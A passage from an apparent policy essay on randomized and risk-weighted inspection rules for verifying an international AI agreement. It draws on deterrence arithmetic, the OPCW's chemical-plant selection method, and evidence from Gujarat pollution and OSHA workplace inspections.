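The calculation above assumes that the cheater will cheat whatever the odds. A cheater who weighs the risk, however, will comply if the chance of inspection is above the deterrence threshold. If inspections always find a violation, this threshold is $b/(b+c)$, where $b$ is the gain from cheating and $c$ is the penalty. If the penalty is 19 times the gain, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. Assigning five inspections by lottery gives each of the 100 sites a 5 percent chance, but in practice the floor should be slightly higher, since at exactly 5 percent the cheater is indifferent. The inspectorate can use the other five inspections against cheaters that the threshold does not deter.

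The next table assumes that half of would-be violators will cheat regardless of the floor, while the other half will comply once it reaches 5 percent.

| Floor | Detection of unresponsive cheaters | Do responsive cheaters go ahead? | Would-be violations that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Yes, with no risk | 75% |
| 2% | 42% | Yes, with a 2% risk | 78% |
| 4% | 34% | Yes, with a 4% risk | 81% |
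| 5% | 30% | No | 35% |
| 10% | 10% | No | 45% |

The mixed design now beats a pure lottery if any would-be violators are unresponsive, because once the responsive ones comply, more lottery visits add nothing. It also beats having no floor unless more than five-sixths of would-be violators are unresponsive.

The worst floor in the table is 4 percent, which takes four inspections away from flagged sites and still deters nobody. An inspectorate that isn't sure of the threshold should therefore set the floor a little above its best estimate, since raising the floor by one point lowers expected detection by only four points, while with a floor one point too low, none of the lottery visits deter anyone.

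A penalty of 19 times the gain may be unrealistic for AI. If a government expected a forbidden system to give it a decisive military advantage, other governments might have no punishment large enough to outweigh that gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates a 32 percent threshold, which corresponds to a penalty of only about twice the gain. The chance of a visit must also be higher if inspectors can miss violations. If they find a violation only half the time, a 5 percent chance of detection requires a 10 percent chance of a visit, and the lottery uses up the whole budget.

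Cheaper lottery visits would make it easier to guarantee every declared site a minimum chance of inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests protecting trade secrets by limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, where they would check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. The proposal covers only the largest clusters, but similar short visits could make this minimum affordable at smaller ones. Scher and colleagues mention limiting the speed of connections between chips to prevent large training runs while still allowing services for customers, and a short visit could check that such limits were still in place. If a short visit costs half as much as a full one, it is the better choice for the lottery whenever it finds violations more than half as often.

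### When the inspectorate doesn't know which cheater it faces

The straight-line calculation also assumed that the inspectorate knew the share of unresponsive cheaters. With no AI agreement and no record of violations, the inspectorate would have little basis on which to estimate that share.

One approach to this kind of ignorance is to minimize *regret*, meaning the detection that the inspectorate gives up by not knowing the cheater's type in advance. If the cheater turns out to be unresponsive, the best rule would have had no floor and 50 percent detection. A floor of $f$ gives $0.5-4f$, so the regret is $4f$. If the cheater turns out to be responsive, the best rule would have been a lottery with 10 percent detection, so the regret is $0.1-f$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

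$$4f=0.1-f,\qquad f=0.02$$

The resulting floor is 2 percent, with two inspections assigned by lottery and eight by weight. The chance of detection is 42 percent for an unresponsive cheater and 2 percent for a responsive one, each 8 percentage points below the best possible. The largest shortfall would be 10 points with no floor and 40 points with a pure lottery.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2023) use this method in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* to place a limited number of intrusion detectors when the defender has a list of possible attackers but doesn't know which one is coming. They note that it is often less conservative than planning for the worst case, which would mean a pure lottery in the 100-site example. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a version for protecting wildlife, forests and fisheries,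 where the defender knows only a range for each target's value to the attacker.

The 2 percent figure depends on how the inspectorate measures regret. Counting percentage points treats a fall from 50 percent to 42 as equal to a fall from 10 percent to 2, though the second leaves a responsive cheater almost free to act. If the inspectorate instead wants the same fraction of the best possible detection in both cases, it should solve

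$$\frac{0.5-4f}{0.5}=\frac{f}{0.1}$$

which gives a floor of 5.6 percent and 56 percent of the best possible detection against either type. This happens to be the result of proportional weights. Alternatively, the inspectorate might keep percentage points but consider a violation by a responsive cheater, such as a government with dozens of sites, to be four times as harmful. The floor would then be 5 percent.

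Minimizing regret therefore supports a floor of about 2 to 6 percent in this example, but it doesn't account for deterrence. If the inspectorate has a reasonable estimate of the deterrence threshold and has the resources to reach it, the threshold is a better guide, because a 2 percent floor would be a poor choice if 5 percent would have prevented the violation.

### Too few inspections to deter everywhere

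If the penalty is only four times the gain, the threshold is 20 percent. Reaching it at all 100 sites would take 20 inspections, but the inspectorate has only ten. A uniform 10 percent chance of a visit would deter nobody. The inspectorate could instead announce that 50 sites will each have a 20 percent chance this year and the other 50 will have none, which would remove the incentive to cheat at half of the sites.

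Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyzes this kind of concentration, using speeding drivers as a metaphor for students taking high-stakes exams. If learning takes students a great deal of effort, a small chance that any given topic will come up may not persuade them to study anything, so it is better to announce exactly what the test will cover. More generally, incentives need to be concentrated when the action they are meant to encourage is burdensome, as compliance is for a state tempted by a forbidden AI project.

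In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) apply similar reasoning to the police. In their opening example, half of 100 citizens will commit a crime unless they are certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police check people at random, everyone has a 50 percent chance of being checked and 50 people commit crimes. If the police announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes commit crimes. Eye color is unrelated to crime in the example and only serves to divide people who otherwise look the same.

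Even then, leaving one group unchecked is usually a mistake. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police generally need at most two levels of checking, and that the lower level should be zero only in special cases. An invented example with 100 companies, each owning one data center, shows why. Suppose every company would cheat if it could, but a 3 percent chance of inspection deters half of them and it takes a 20 percent chance to deter the other half. The inspectorate can't tell which companies are which and can carry out ten inspections.

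| Rule | Companies that cheat |
|---|---|
| 10% at every site | 50 |
| 20% at 50 sites, none at the others | 50 |
| 20% at 41 sites, 3% at the other 59 | About 30 |

In the last row, only the harder-to-deter half of the 59 companies cheat. The 3 percent floor uses fewer than two inspections and deters as many companies as that number can, while the other eight inspections go where they can deter everyone. The theory of crackdowns therefore supports a floor when violators differ in how easily they can be deterred, even though it first seems to be a reason against floors.

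Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders did something similar with speed cameras. They announced which section of highway they would monitor and during which six-hour period, but not the exact place or time. Eeckhout and colleagues analyzed radar data on 6.5 million cars from 2000 to 2003. On one major highway, an announcement raised a driver's chance of being monitored from about 0.8 percent to 20 percent and reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5 to 15.5 percent, depending on the statistical model. On another, the reduction was 8 to 18.7 percent. Speeding did not fall on roads without announcements.

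The large increase in monitoring had only a modest effect, and speeding is a weak comparison for secret AI development. A driver can decide in a second to speed and faces a small fine, while a government would plan a violation for months and consider the consequences. The Belgian results are more useful for judging whether an inspectorate can run announced crackdowns while keeping some monitoring elsewhere than for judging how strongly either would deter a state.

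The bigger problem is that crackdowns work only if violators can't move to the group with fewer checks. People can't easily change their eye color, and a company with one data center can't easily acquire another. But if one government controls all 100 sites and inspectors announce that 50 of them will get no visits, the government can cheat at those 50.

An inspectorate could crack down on a few states instead of spreading its inspections across every site. If five states had 20 sites each, giving every site in one state a 20 percent chance of inspection would take four inspections. Ten inspections could cover two states, with two left over. The other three states would know that they could cheat that year with little risk, and if the crackdown rotated, they would learn from the schedule how long they had. Halving the number of speeders makes a road safer, but an AI agreement has failed if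 it allows three governments to train forbidden models. If the budget can't reach the threshold at every site that a government could use, I would look for more inspections or heavier penalties before trying a crackdown.

### What inspectors learn from the lottery

Visiting unflagged sites also shows the inspectorate how often violations occur where it had no reason to suspect them, which it needs to know to judge its flags. Suppose inspectors find unregistered chips at two of the ten flagged sites. If they would have found them at a fifth of the other sites too, the flags are useless. The American export officials described earlier could not tell whether their targeting worked, because they had no random checks to compare with their targeted ones.

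Without such a comparison, the risk weights can also become self-confirming. If inspectors visit only data centers with military tenants, every violation on record will be at one of those sites. A statistical model trained on those records will keep ranking them as the riskiest, and inspectors will keep returning to them, even if civilian sites violate the rules just as often. Lottery visits add training examples from the rest of the list.

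They also allow the inspectorate to estimate how common a problem is across all sites, using a method called the *Horvitz–Thompson estimate*. Each site where inspectors find the problem counts as $1/q_i$ sites, where $q_i$ is its selection probability:

$$\text{estimated number of sites with the problem}=\sum_{i\ \text{found}}\frac{1}{q_i}$$

Under the two-part draw, an unflagged site with a registry error counts as 20 sites, because inspectors had a 1 in 20 chance of visiting it. A flagged site with an error counts as about 1.8. If inspectors find one of each, the estimate is about 22 sites with errors. The method is correct on average, but only if every site has a chance above zero, because no weighting can make up for sites that inspectors could never have visited.

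Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested several selection rules on past American tax audits. In each simulated year, a rule chose 600 tax returns from more than 10,000. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered \$43.6 million, but the resulting estimates of average underpayment were off by 16.4 percent. Choosing a tenth of the 600 at random and the rest by predicted underpayment cut that error to 6.1 percent. It still recovered \$41.3 million, and the difference in money recovered was too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing all 600 at random recovered only \$12.7 million.

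Henderson and colleagues also designed a rule that sorts returns into groups by risk and draws from each group with a known probability. The rule gave unbiased estimates and recovered about as much money as the best alternatives, but its estimates varied more from one run to another. Setting a minimum probability for each group reduced that variation. A minimum selection probability does the same for an inspectorate. Without one, a site might have only a 1 percent chance of selection, and it would then count as 100 sites in the estimate in the rare year when inspectors found a problem there.

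In the tax simulation, the random share did not increase the money recovered. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the targeted rule may have explored enough by accident, partly because the mix of returns changed every year and the predictions were often wrong. Data centers change less, so always inspecting the sites with the highest weights could mean returning to the same ten buildings every year. An inspectorate therefore probably has more to gain from a lottery than a tax agency does.

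But ten inspections a year are too few to produce precise statistics. Suppose nine of the 90 unflagged sites have registry errors. In 62 percent of years, the five lottery visits would miss all nine, and the estimated error rate for unflagged sites would be zero. After five years, inspectors would have made about 22 visits to unflagged sites. If they found no problems, the inspectorate could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one in eight unflagged sites had a problem. The lottery can therefore reveal common problems, such as careless record-keeping or a power test that raises too many false alarms, but it can't show that there are no secret training runs.

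### Ways to undermine a floor

A floor can be too small to matter. Even 5 percent a year is less than it may sound. The chance that inspectors visit a given unflagged site at least once in five years is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$$

or 23 percent. After five years, about 70 of the 90 unflagged sites would not have had a single visit. With a 2 percent floor, the chance would be under 10 percent. Governments should not describe such a floor as a guarantee that inspectors will get to every site, because it guarantees only a chance. To have a 90 percent chance of visiting each site within five years, the inspectorate would need a floor of about 37 percent.

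How much this matters depends on how long the violation can be detected. A six-month training run has at most one year's 5 percent chance of being inspected, and less if the visit comes before the run starts and the run leaves no trace. A stock of chips that must stay hidden for five years has the full 23 percent chance. At 23 percent, a penalty of about 3.4 times the gain is enough to deter a cheater, compared with 19 times at 5 percent.

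The inspectorate may also divert lottery visits to follow up tips, because a new report of a secret training run will seem more urgent than a visit to a randomly chosen data center with a clean record. If it diverts three of the five lottery visits, the floor falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, and responsive cheaters in the earlier example no longer comply. A state could cause this deliberately by planting tips.

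The state would probably also notice if inspectors cut the lottery. If it knows which sites they consider suspicious, it can count visits to the others. Five lottery visits would include at least three unflagged sites in more than 99 percent of years, so a year with only two visits to unflagged sites would be a strong sign of a cut. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason for assuming that a defender can commit to random choices, which is that attackers watch what it does over time, so it builds a reputation. An inspectorate that kept taking visits from its lottery would build a reputation for not keeping that commitment.

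Tips could also use up all ten visits by June, and a state that had counted the visits would then be free to cheat, as in von Stengel's model. It would be better to make tips compete for the five targeted visits and keep a separate reserve of visits for tips too serious to wait.

This makes the inspectorate less flexible, and Avenhaus and Kilgour warn against fixed rules like a floor. The two-part draw limits the problem by fixing only the number of lottery visits. The inspectorate can still decide how long each visit lasts and where to send the other five.

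Operators may also ask for an exemption after a recent visit, which seems fair, especially if inspections interrupt work. But exempting sites from the lottery for three years after a lottery visit would leave 15 of them exempt at any time, most of them unflagged, and a cheater could start a training run at one the day after the inspectors left. An inspectorate might agree to exemptions in order to cover more sites, but the other 85 sites' chance of selection would rise only from 5 percent to 5.9.

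The same problem can arise within a single year if the inspectorate never visits a site twice that year. To avoid it, the lottery has to include sites that inspectors have already visited. Some visits will be repeats, which lowers expected detection in the example from 30 percent to about 29 percent. A clean visit is a good reason to lower a site's risk weight, and so its chance of a targeted visit, but it should not change the site's chance of being drawn in the lottery.

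## How chemical weapons inspectors combine weighting and chance

The treaty banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, has used a weighted lottery since 2000 to choose which ordinary chemical plants to inspect. Its current selection rule is a mixed design, and the OPCW has published figures on how well it works.

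States declare plants that handle chemicals listed in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 chemicals have small-scale legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have large-scale legitimate uses. States also declare "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. These plants could be switched to making weapon ingredients. The next table uses 2024 figures from the OPCW (2025).

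| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Visits | Share visited | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

The OPCW therefore weights sites by risk before selecting any at random. Plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals get longer and more frequent visits. Random selection matters most for the last group, where inspectors can visit only about one site in 32 each year.

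The treaty requires random selection for that group, weighted by a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals by member states, but it doesn't give a formula. From 2002 to 2007, the OPCW drew a state first, with equal chances for all, and then a site within it. The only plant in one country was therefore as likely to get a visit as all the plants in another country put together. A single draw of sites replaced this in 2008, and the present rule dates from 2011.

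### Scoring a plant

The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) gives each site a relevance score, which the OPCW calls A15. Gülay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, write it as

$$s=N^{1.5}\times M\times G\times P\times A$$

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make organic chemicals | The number of plants |
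| M | The site's yearly output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 |
| G | The type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Whether any plant makes organic compounds of phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if so, otherwise 1 |
| A | Years since the last inspection | Years divided by 10, but never more than 1 |

Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine matter because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. The output factor is highest for medium-sized sites, perhaps because the largest tend to make a single bulk product in equipment that is hard to convert.

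A site with one plant, a small output and harmless products scores 1. A site with four plants, an output of 5,000 tonnes, a phosphorus compound and the most worrying type of product scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7, or 1,176. Two years after an inspection, the same site would score 235. In its reports, the OPCW treats a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low.

The score estimates how useful a site would be for making weapons, whether or not anyone suspects the site of doing so. That makes it closer to the stakes weights discussed earlier than to a risk weight built from tips and anomalies. It also holds up fairly well against a responsive cheater. A government can calculate its own plants' scores, because the formula is public and most of the data come from its own declarations, but a plant with a low score is usually a poor place to make nerve gas.

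The weak point of the scores is that governments supply the data behind them. If a government leaves a phosphorus plant out of its declaration, the site's score may fall to a seventh of what it should be. Visits to low-scoring sites are partly a check on these declarations.

In 2011 the OPCW regrouped the product types in the formula so that the scores would better match what inspectors had found at the sites.

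### Three pools, and a fourth for repeat visits

Each year the OPCW ranks each state's uninspected sites by score. The top third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. The OPCW then combines all the states' A pools into one, and does the same with B and C. Previously inspected sites go into pool D.

The OPCW sets aside some of each year's visits for pool D. This share was 5 percent from 2005 to 2011 and 20 percent in 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85 percent go to pool A, 10 percent to pool B and 5 percent to pool C. If the three pools are the same size, the average site in pool A is 17 times as likely to get a visit as the average site in pool C, and the average site in pool B is twice as likely.

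In 2015 the OPCW planned 135 first visits. If each pool had contained 1,000 sites, the average chance of a visit that year would have been 11.5 percent in pool A, 1.4 percent in pool B and 0.7 percent in pool C, compared with 4.5 percent under uniform random selection.

The OPCW describes the split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. But even if a visit always exposed a violation, a 0.7 percent chance of inspection would deter a cheater only if the penalty were nearly 150 times the gain. A site's chance can rise, though, because as inspectors work through pool A, the OPCW moves the sites they visit to pool D and divides the remaining ones into thirds again. A site that starts in pool C can eventually reach pool A even if its score stays the same.

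### A second floor inside each pool

Selection within a pool is also a mixture. The OPCW first calculates two shares for each state. For the geographical share, a state with $n$ sites in the pool gets $1+\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$ points. For the technical share, it gets $1+\tfrac12\sqrt{S}$ points, where $S$ is the sum of its sites' scores. Dividing the state's points of each kind by the total for all states gives its geographical share $g$ and technical share $t$.

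The state's sites split $g$ equally and split $t$ in proportion to their scores. The chance that one draw from the pool picks a site with score $s$ is the average of the two:

$$P=\frac12\left(\frac{g}{n}+t\,\frac{s}{S}\right)$$

Suppose a state has four sites in pool A, and $g$ and $t$ are both 10 percent.

| Score | Part of $g$ | Part of $t$ | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
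| 60 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 2.5% | 0.75% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 1.4% |

The top site's score is 30 times the bottom site's, but its chance of selection is less than four times as high. A site's chance per draw can't fall below half of $g/n$, which is 1.25 percent here, however low its score. This minimum applies within each pool, in addition to the 10 and 5 percent that the OPCW reserves for pools B and C.

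### What the rule achieved

The 2011 document predicted that 54 percent of visits would go to high-relevance sites. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives a figure of 40 percent for 2022. High-relevance sites made up 22 percent of all sites, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be on the inspection plan as any other site.

Earlier years were similar. In 2019, high-relevance sites made up 16 percent of all sites and received 31 percent of the visits, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020). In 2021, they made up 22 percent of sites and received 37 percent of the visits, according to the OPCW's report of the same name (2022).

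The figures for 2021 and 2022 are for planned inspections. Because of the pandemic, inspectors carried out 38 of the 162 inspections planned for 2021. The 2022 budget covered only 110, but the OPCW analyzed a plan of 162 to compare the years.

Targeting between the pools worked because the rule fixes each pool's share of visits. Within the pools, the score had little effect. Sites with scores below 10 made up 14 percent of pool A in 2022 but 25 percent of its planned visits. High-relevance sites made up 37 percent of the pool and 42 percent of its planned visits.

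In 2020 the OPCW concluded that the rule had only partially achieved its goals, and recommended changing the probabilities within pools to favor the most relevant sites. The next two reports cited here found the same weakness but dropped the recommendation and concluded that the rule achieved its goals. The 2023 report also contradicts itself, since one paragraph describes the rule as selecting relatively more low-relevance sites and another describes it as selecting relatively fewer.

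None of these figures shows how well the rule catches violations. Sengupta and Hassan point out in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors detected no violations in 521 inspections of these plants between 2000 and 2007. There may have been none to find. But even if the 521 sites had been a uniform random sample and inspectors never missed a violation, the result would be compatible with violations at up to about 0.6 percent of the more than 4,560 sites, or about 26 sites.

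Inspections are much better at finding ordinary mistakes. Of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, 108 ended with a recommendation that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in the declarations also led to three visits to plants that weren't open to inspection.

### Why the score has so little effect

One cause is that the OPCW ranks sites within each state rather than across the world. A country with only harmless plants still has a third of them in pool A, while a country with hundreds of plants suitable for making weapons has a third of those in pool C.

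Rounding adds a further oddity. When a state has one unvisited site left, the rule puts it in pool B, whatever its score.

The square roots matter even more. Suppose a small state has three unvisited sites, one in each pool, and its site in pool A scores 1. A large state has 300 sites in pool A, each with a score of 100. The small state's site in pool A gets 1.5 geographical points, while the large state's 300 sites share 9.7, or 0.03 each. The small state's site also gets 1.5 technical points, and each of the large state's gets 0.29. The small state's site is therefore at least five times as likely to be drawn as any one of the large state's, even though each of those has 100 times its score.

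This follows from the treaty's demand for a fair geographical spread. The OPCW's member states have asked for inspections each year in at least half of the states with sites open to inspection, and in 60 percent if possible. The plan for 2022 included 42 of 79 states, or 53 percent. Reaching 60 percent would have required 48 states.

That goal is getting harder to reach under the present rule. Three-quarters of the states have few or no unvisited sites left, and most of the rest will soon be in the same position, leaving only four or five with many. Since most visits go to pools A, B and C, a growing share will be in those few states unless the OPCW reserves more visits for sites it has already inspected.

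### Caps on visits to one state

The treaty limits these visits to three per state in a calendar year, plus 5 percent of the state's declared Schedule 3 and other sites, or to 20 if that is lower. No single site can have more than two.

| Declared sites in the state | Most visits per year | Highest average chance of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
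| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

When the lottery selects more sites in a state than the cap allows, the OPCW gives the extra visits to other states, in the order in which the lottery selected their sites. Partly for this reason, Asian states had 59 percent of the sites in 2022 but only 51 percent of the planned visits.

The caps protect states from too many inspections, but they limit inspectors most in states with many plants, where a cheater has the most choice. A government with 1,000 plants can always find one whose chance of inspection in a given year is 2 percent or less, however the OPCW sets its weights. After the twentieth visit of the year, it also knows there will be no more under this part of the treaty until January.

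Moving visits between states also means that the formula no longer gives a site's true selection probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate described earlier depends on these probabilities, but simulation could supply them. According to Gülay and Forman, the OPCW runs several rounds of simulated draws before each year's real one and uses them to check the data and the spread of visits.

### The missing proposals by states

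The rule leaves out the treaty's third weighting factor, proposals by member states. The treaty requires states to agree on a basis for these proposals, and they have not done so. In 2004 the United States and Switzerland proposed letting states give nomination points to particular plants, which would have raised those plants' chances in the lottery. Two more proposals with nomination points followed, in 2005 and 2007. The OPCW then adopted a formula without nomination points as an interim measure, and in 2023 it still described the 2011 rule as interim. In 2024 states were still consulting on how well the selection works.

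As a result, a tip cannot change a plant's chance of being selected for a routine inspection. A state that suspects a particular plant can request a challenge inspection, but no state did so in 2024. There is no intermediate option, such as quietly doubling a plant's chance of a visit because of a weak tip.

Apart from the date of the last inspection, the score uses only lasting attributes of the plant. The start of a violation would not change the score unless the state declared the resulting change at the plant. The OPCW's routine selection makes no use of signals that a violation produces, although the calculation with power alarms showed how valuable they can be.

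### A proposed improvement

Sengupta and Hassan looked for a better way to divide visits among states. They noted that no one had shown either the OPCW's formulas or the alternatives to be the best by any stated measure. They suggested maximizing the expected number of states in which inspectors detect at least one violation. A second violation in the same state adds nothing to this measure, because the first would already justify closer inspection there.

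They tested several rules on 2006 data for 77 states. If inspectors make 100 visits and each has a 1 percent chance of detecting a violation, they detect violations in an average of 0.949 states when every state has an equal chance of selection. The OPCW's square-root formula raises this to 0.978, and the best possible rule raises it to 0.982. In every case they tested, the best rule improves on the square-root formula by less than 2 percent, so the OPCW would gain little by switching.

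Under the best rule, a state's chance of selection rises with its number of sites up to 340 and then stays level. At 340 sites, the cap on visits to the state reaches its maximum of 20. Any visits drawn above the cap count as wasted in the model, though in practice the OPCW moves them elsewhere.

The model covers only the geographical part of the formula and assumes that every visit is equally likely to detect a violation. It therefore can't help with a cheater who chooses the site least likely to be visited, or with scores that hardly affect selection.

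### Fitting the rule to AI sites

An AI agreement would probably cover far fewer sites. If it covered 100, inspectors could visit every one each year by making as many visits as the OPCW makes to ordinary chemical plants, which is 137 a year. However, a large data center might take much longer to search than the eight inspector-days the OPCW spends on an average visit. The OPCW's treatment of Schedule 1 and 2 plants may be the better model for the largest data centers, with a lottery for the smaller ones.

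The three pools would work poorly for a short list of sites. Suppose one state owns the 100 sites in the earlier example and the inspectorate divides ten visits among the pools in the OPCW's proportions. All ten flagged sites go into pool A, along with 23 others whose weights happen to be slightly higher than the rest. Within each pool, the inspectorate allocates half the visits equally and half by risk weight.

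| | Flagged sites | Unflagged, pool A | Pool B | Pool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 10 | 23 | 33 | 34 |
| Chance of a visit | 47% | 17% | 3% | 1.5% |

Expected detection is 26 percent and worst-case detection is 1.5 percent. The two-part draw with a 5 percent floor does better on both, with 30 percent and 5 percent. The pools waste visits by giving very different chances to 90 sites that are almost equally risky. If the inspectorate kept each flagged site's chance at 47 percent and spread the other visits evenly, expected detection would still be 26 percent, but worst-case detection would rise to 5.9 percent. (The OPCW does put sites in the same state with exactly equal scores in the same pool, but a tiny difference is enough to separate them.)

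Copying the caps would do more harm. The United States and China have most of the largest AI data centers and the most sites to choose from. Under the OPCW's cap, a state with 100 sites could receive only eight visits a year. An inspectorate could reach the 32 percent threshold calculated in *Agreements Have a Clock* at every site only in states with nine sites or fewer. Limiting the length of each visit, or how much of a site inspectors may see, would protect operators without assuring a large state that most of its data centers will not be inspected that year.

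Lowering a site's score after a visit also suits AI poorly. Under the OPCW's formula, a site's score drops by 90 percent in the year after an inspection and takes ten years to recover. Some member states had complained about frequent return visits, and changes in 2019 made quick returns even rarer. In the 2022 plan, only 16 of 162 visits were to sites inspected before. Rare return visits may be reasonable for a chemical plant, whose reactors and pipes can take years to replace. But an operator can bring new chips into a data center within weeks, and the earlier objection to exempting recently visited sites from the lottery applies here too.

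A related problem is that the weights can go out of date. The OPCW selected the sites for its 2022 inspections on November 5, 2021, using the declarations it had that day. An AI inspectorate that did the same would base its December inspections on information 13 months old. Drawing each site shortly before the visit, suggested earlier as a protection against leaks, would also let the inspectorate use up-to-date weights.

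## What regulators' inspections show about targeting and randomness

The OPCW's figures show which plants its inspectors visit, but not whether the visits change what the plants do or whether visits to other plants would have achieved more. To find out, a regulator has to choose some visits at random and compare the results. Domestic regulators have done this for factory pollution, workplace injuries and tax returns. None of these is much like a secret training run, but the regulators' records are the nearest thing to an experiment on targeting.

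### Extra inspections of factories in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it has too few inspectors for the number of plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator at 960 heavily polluting plants. They chose about half of the plants by lot to receive extra inspections. (J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a network of economists who run field experiments, counts 481 plants in this group and 479 in the comparison group. The tables published later have 480 in each.)

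Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year. These plants received more than twice as many inspections as those in the comparison group. The regulator could not choose which plants got the extra visits. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came from.

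At the end of the study, the researchers measured pollution themselves. About 61 percent of the comparison plants' readings were within the legal limits. The extra inspections raised that share by about 3.7 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The inspections did not measurably change the share of readings below twice, five times or ten times the limit, so the small gain probably came from plants that were already close to complying.

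Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections achieved so little because they went to the wrong plants. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. The regulator concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of the plants got less than one. The researchers used the experiment to fit a model of these choices. In the model, the regulator's own inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, so this estimate depends on the model as well as on the experiment.

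The regulator also seems to have known more about plants' pollution than it had written down. Duflo and colleagues took their own pollution readings at the comparison plants and did not give them to the regulator. In the year after the experiment, plants with readings at least five times the limit got about 0.7 more inspections than compliant plants, against an average of 1.4. The overall link between pollution and inspections was just as strong after the researchers allowed for the regulator's own recent readings. Perhaps inspectors had heard complaints from neighbors or could see the smoke.

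Even so, the regulator's information was poor, and the researchers calculate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. They also simulated how best to target 900 plants with better or worse information. When the regulator could observe only 15 percent of the variation in pollution, the best rule concentrated visits on the few plants that looked worst. When it could observe 60 percent, the best rule spread visits more widely, because a plant that looked only moderately dirty was then more likely to be worth a visit.

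The simulation assumes that even a weak signal points in the right direction and that plants can't choose which signals they give off. A state can break both assumptions by feeding inspectors false tips about its innocent sites or by moving a violation away from a suspicious site. The simulation's result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier advice that an inspectorate should accept a higher random floor if it distrusts its intelligence.

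Weak penalties are another possible reason for the small effect. After an inspection or a later step in a case, the regulator took no further action about 83 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of the time even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' account for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, describes firms as having access to the technology to pollute less but only weak incentives to do so. A letter reminding plants of their legal obligations had no significant effect either.

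Each plant in the first group of the Gujarat experiment was due at least one visit a year, so the minimum yearly chance of inspection was 100 percent, yet compliance hardly rose. A 5 percent minimum in an AI agreement would do less, unless governments were much more willing to punish violations than the officials in Gujarat were.

### Lotteries for workplace safety inspections

From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran an inspection program that combined targeting with random selection. Each year it put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list. Local offices often had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on a list, so software randomly selected which ones they would inspect.

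*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used these lotteries to measure the effect of inspections. It compared about 7,000 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists in which the software assigned an inspection with about 9,200 in which it did not. An inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep somebody away from work) over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

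They then estimated how many more injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. They trained one model to predict how many injuries each workplace would have, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. Inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as the actual program did. Inspecting those predicted to have the most injuries was nearly as good. Either rule could have been worth up to \$850 million over the decade.

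A regulator has to choose which workplaces to inspect before it knows the results, so Johnson and colleagues also trained their models on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and tested them on those for 2007 to 2010. Assigning an inspection to one of the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries prevented about 0.8 serious injuries a year, compared with about 0.2 for an average workplace in the full study. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel urge OSHA to adopt this kind of targeting.

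OSHA had a great advantage over an AI inspectorate, because it knew about injuries at workplaces its inspectors had never visited. Employers reported them in a yearly survey, and workplaces not selected in the lottery averaged about 4.6 serious injuries a year. The survey therefore provided plenty of examples for the models from both inspected and uninspected workplaces. No state will report its own secret training runs in a survey, so an AI inspectorate would learn about violations mainly where it sent inspectors.

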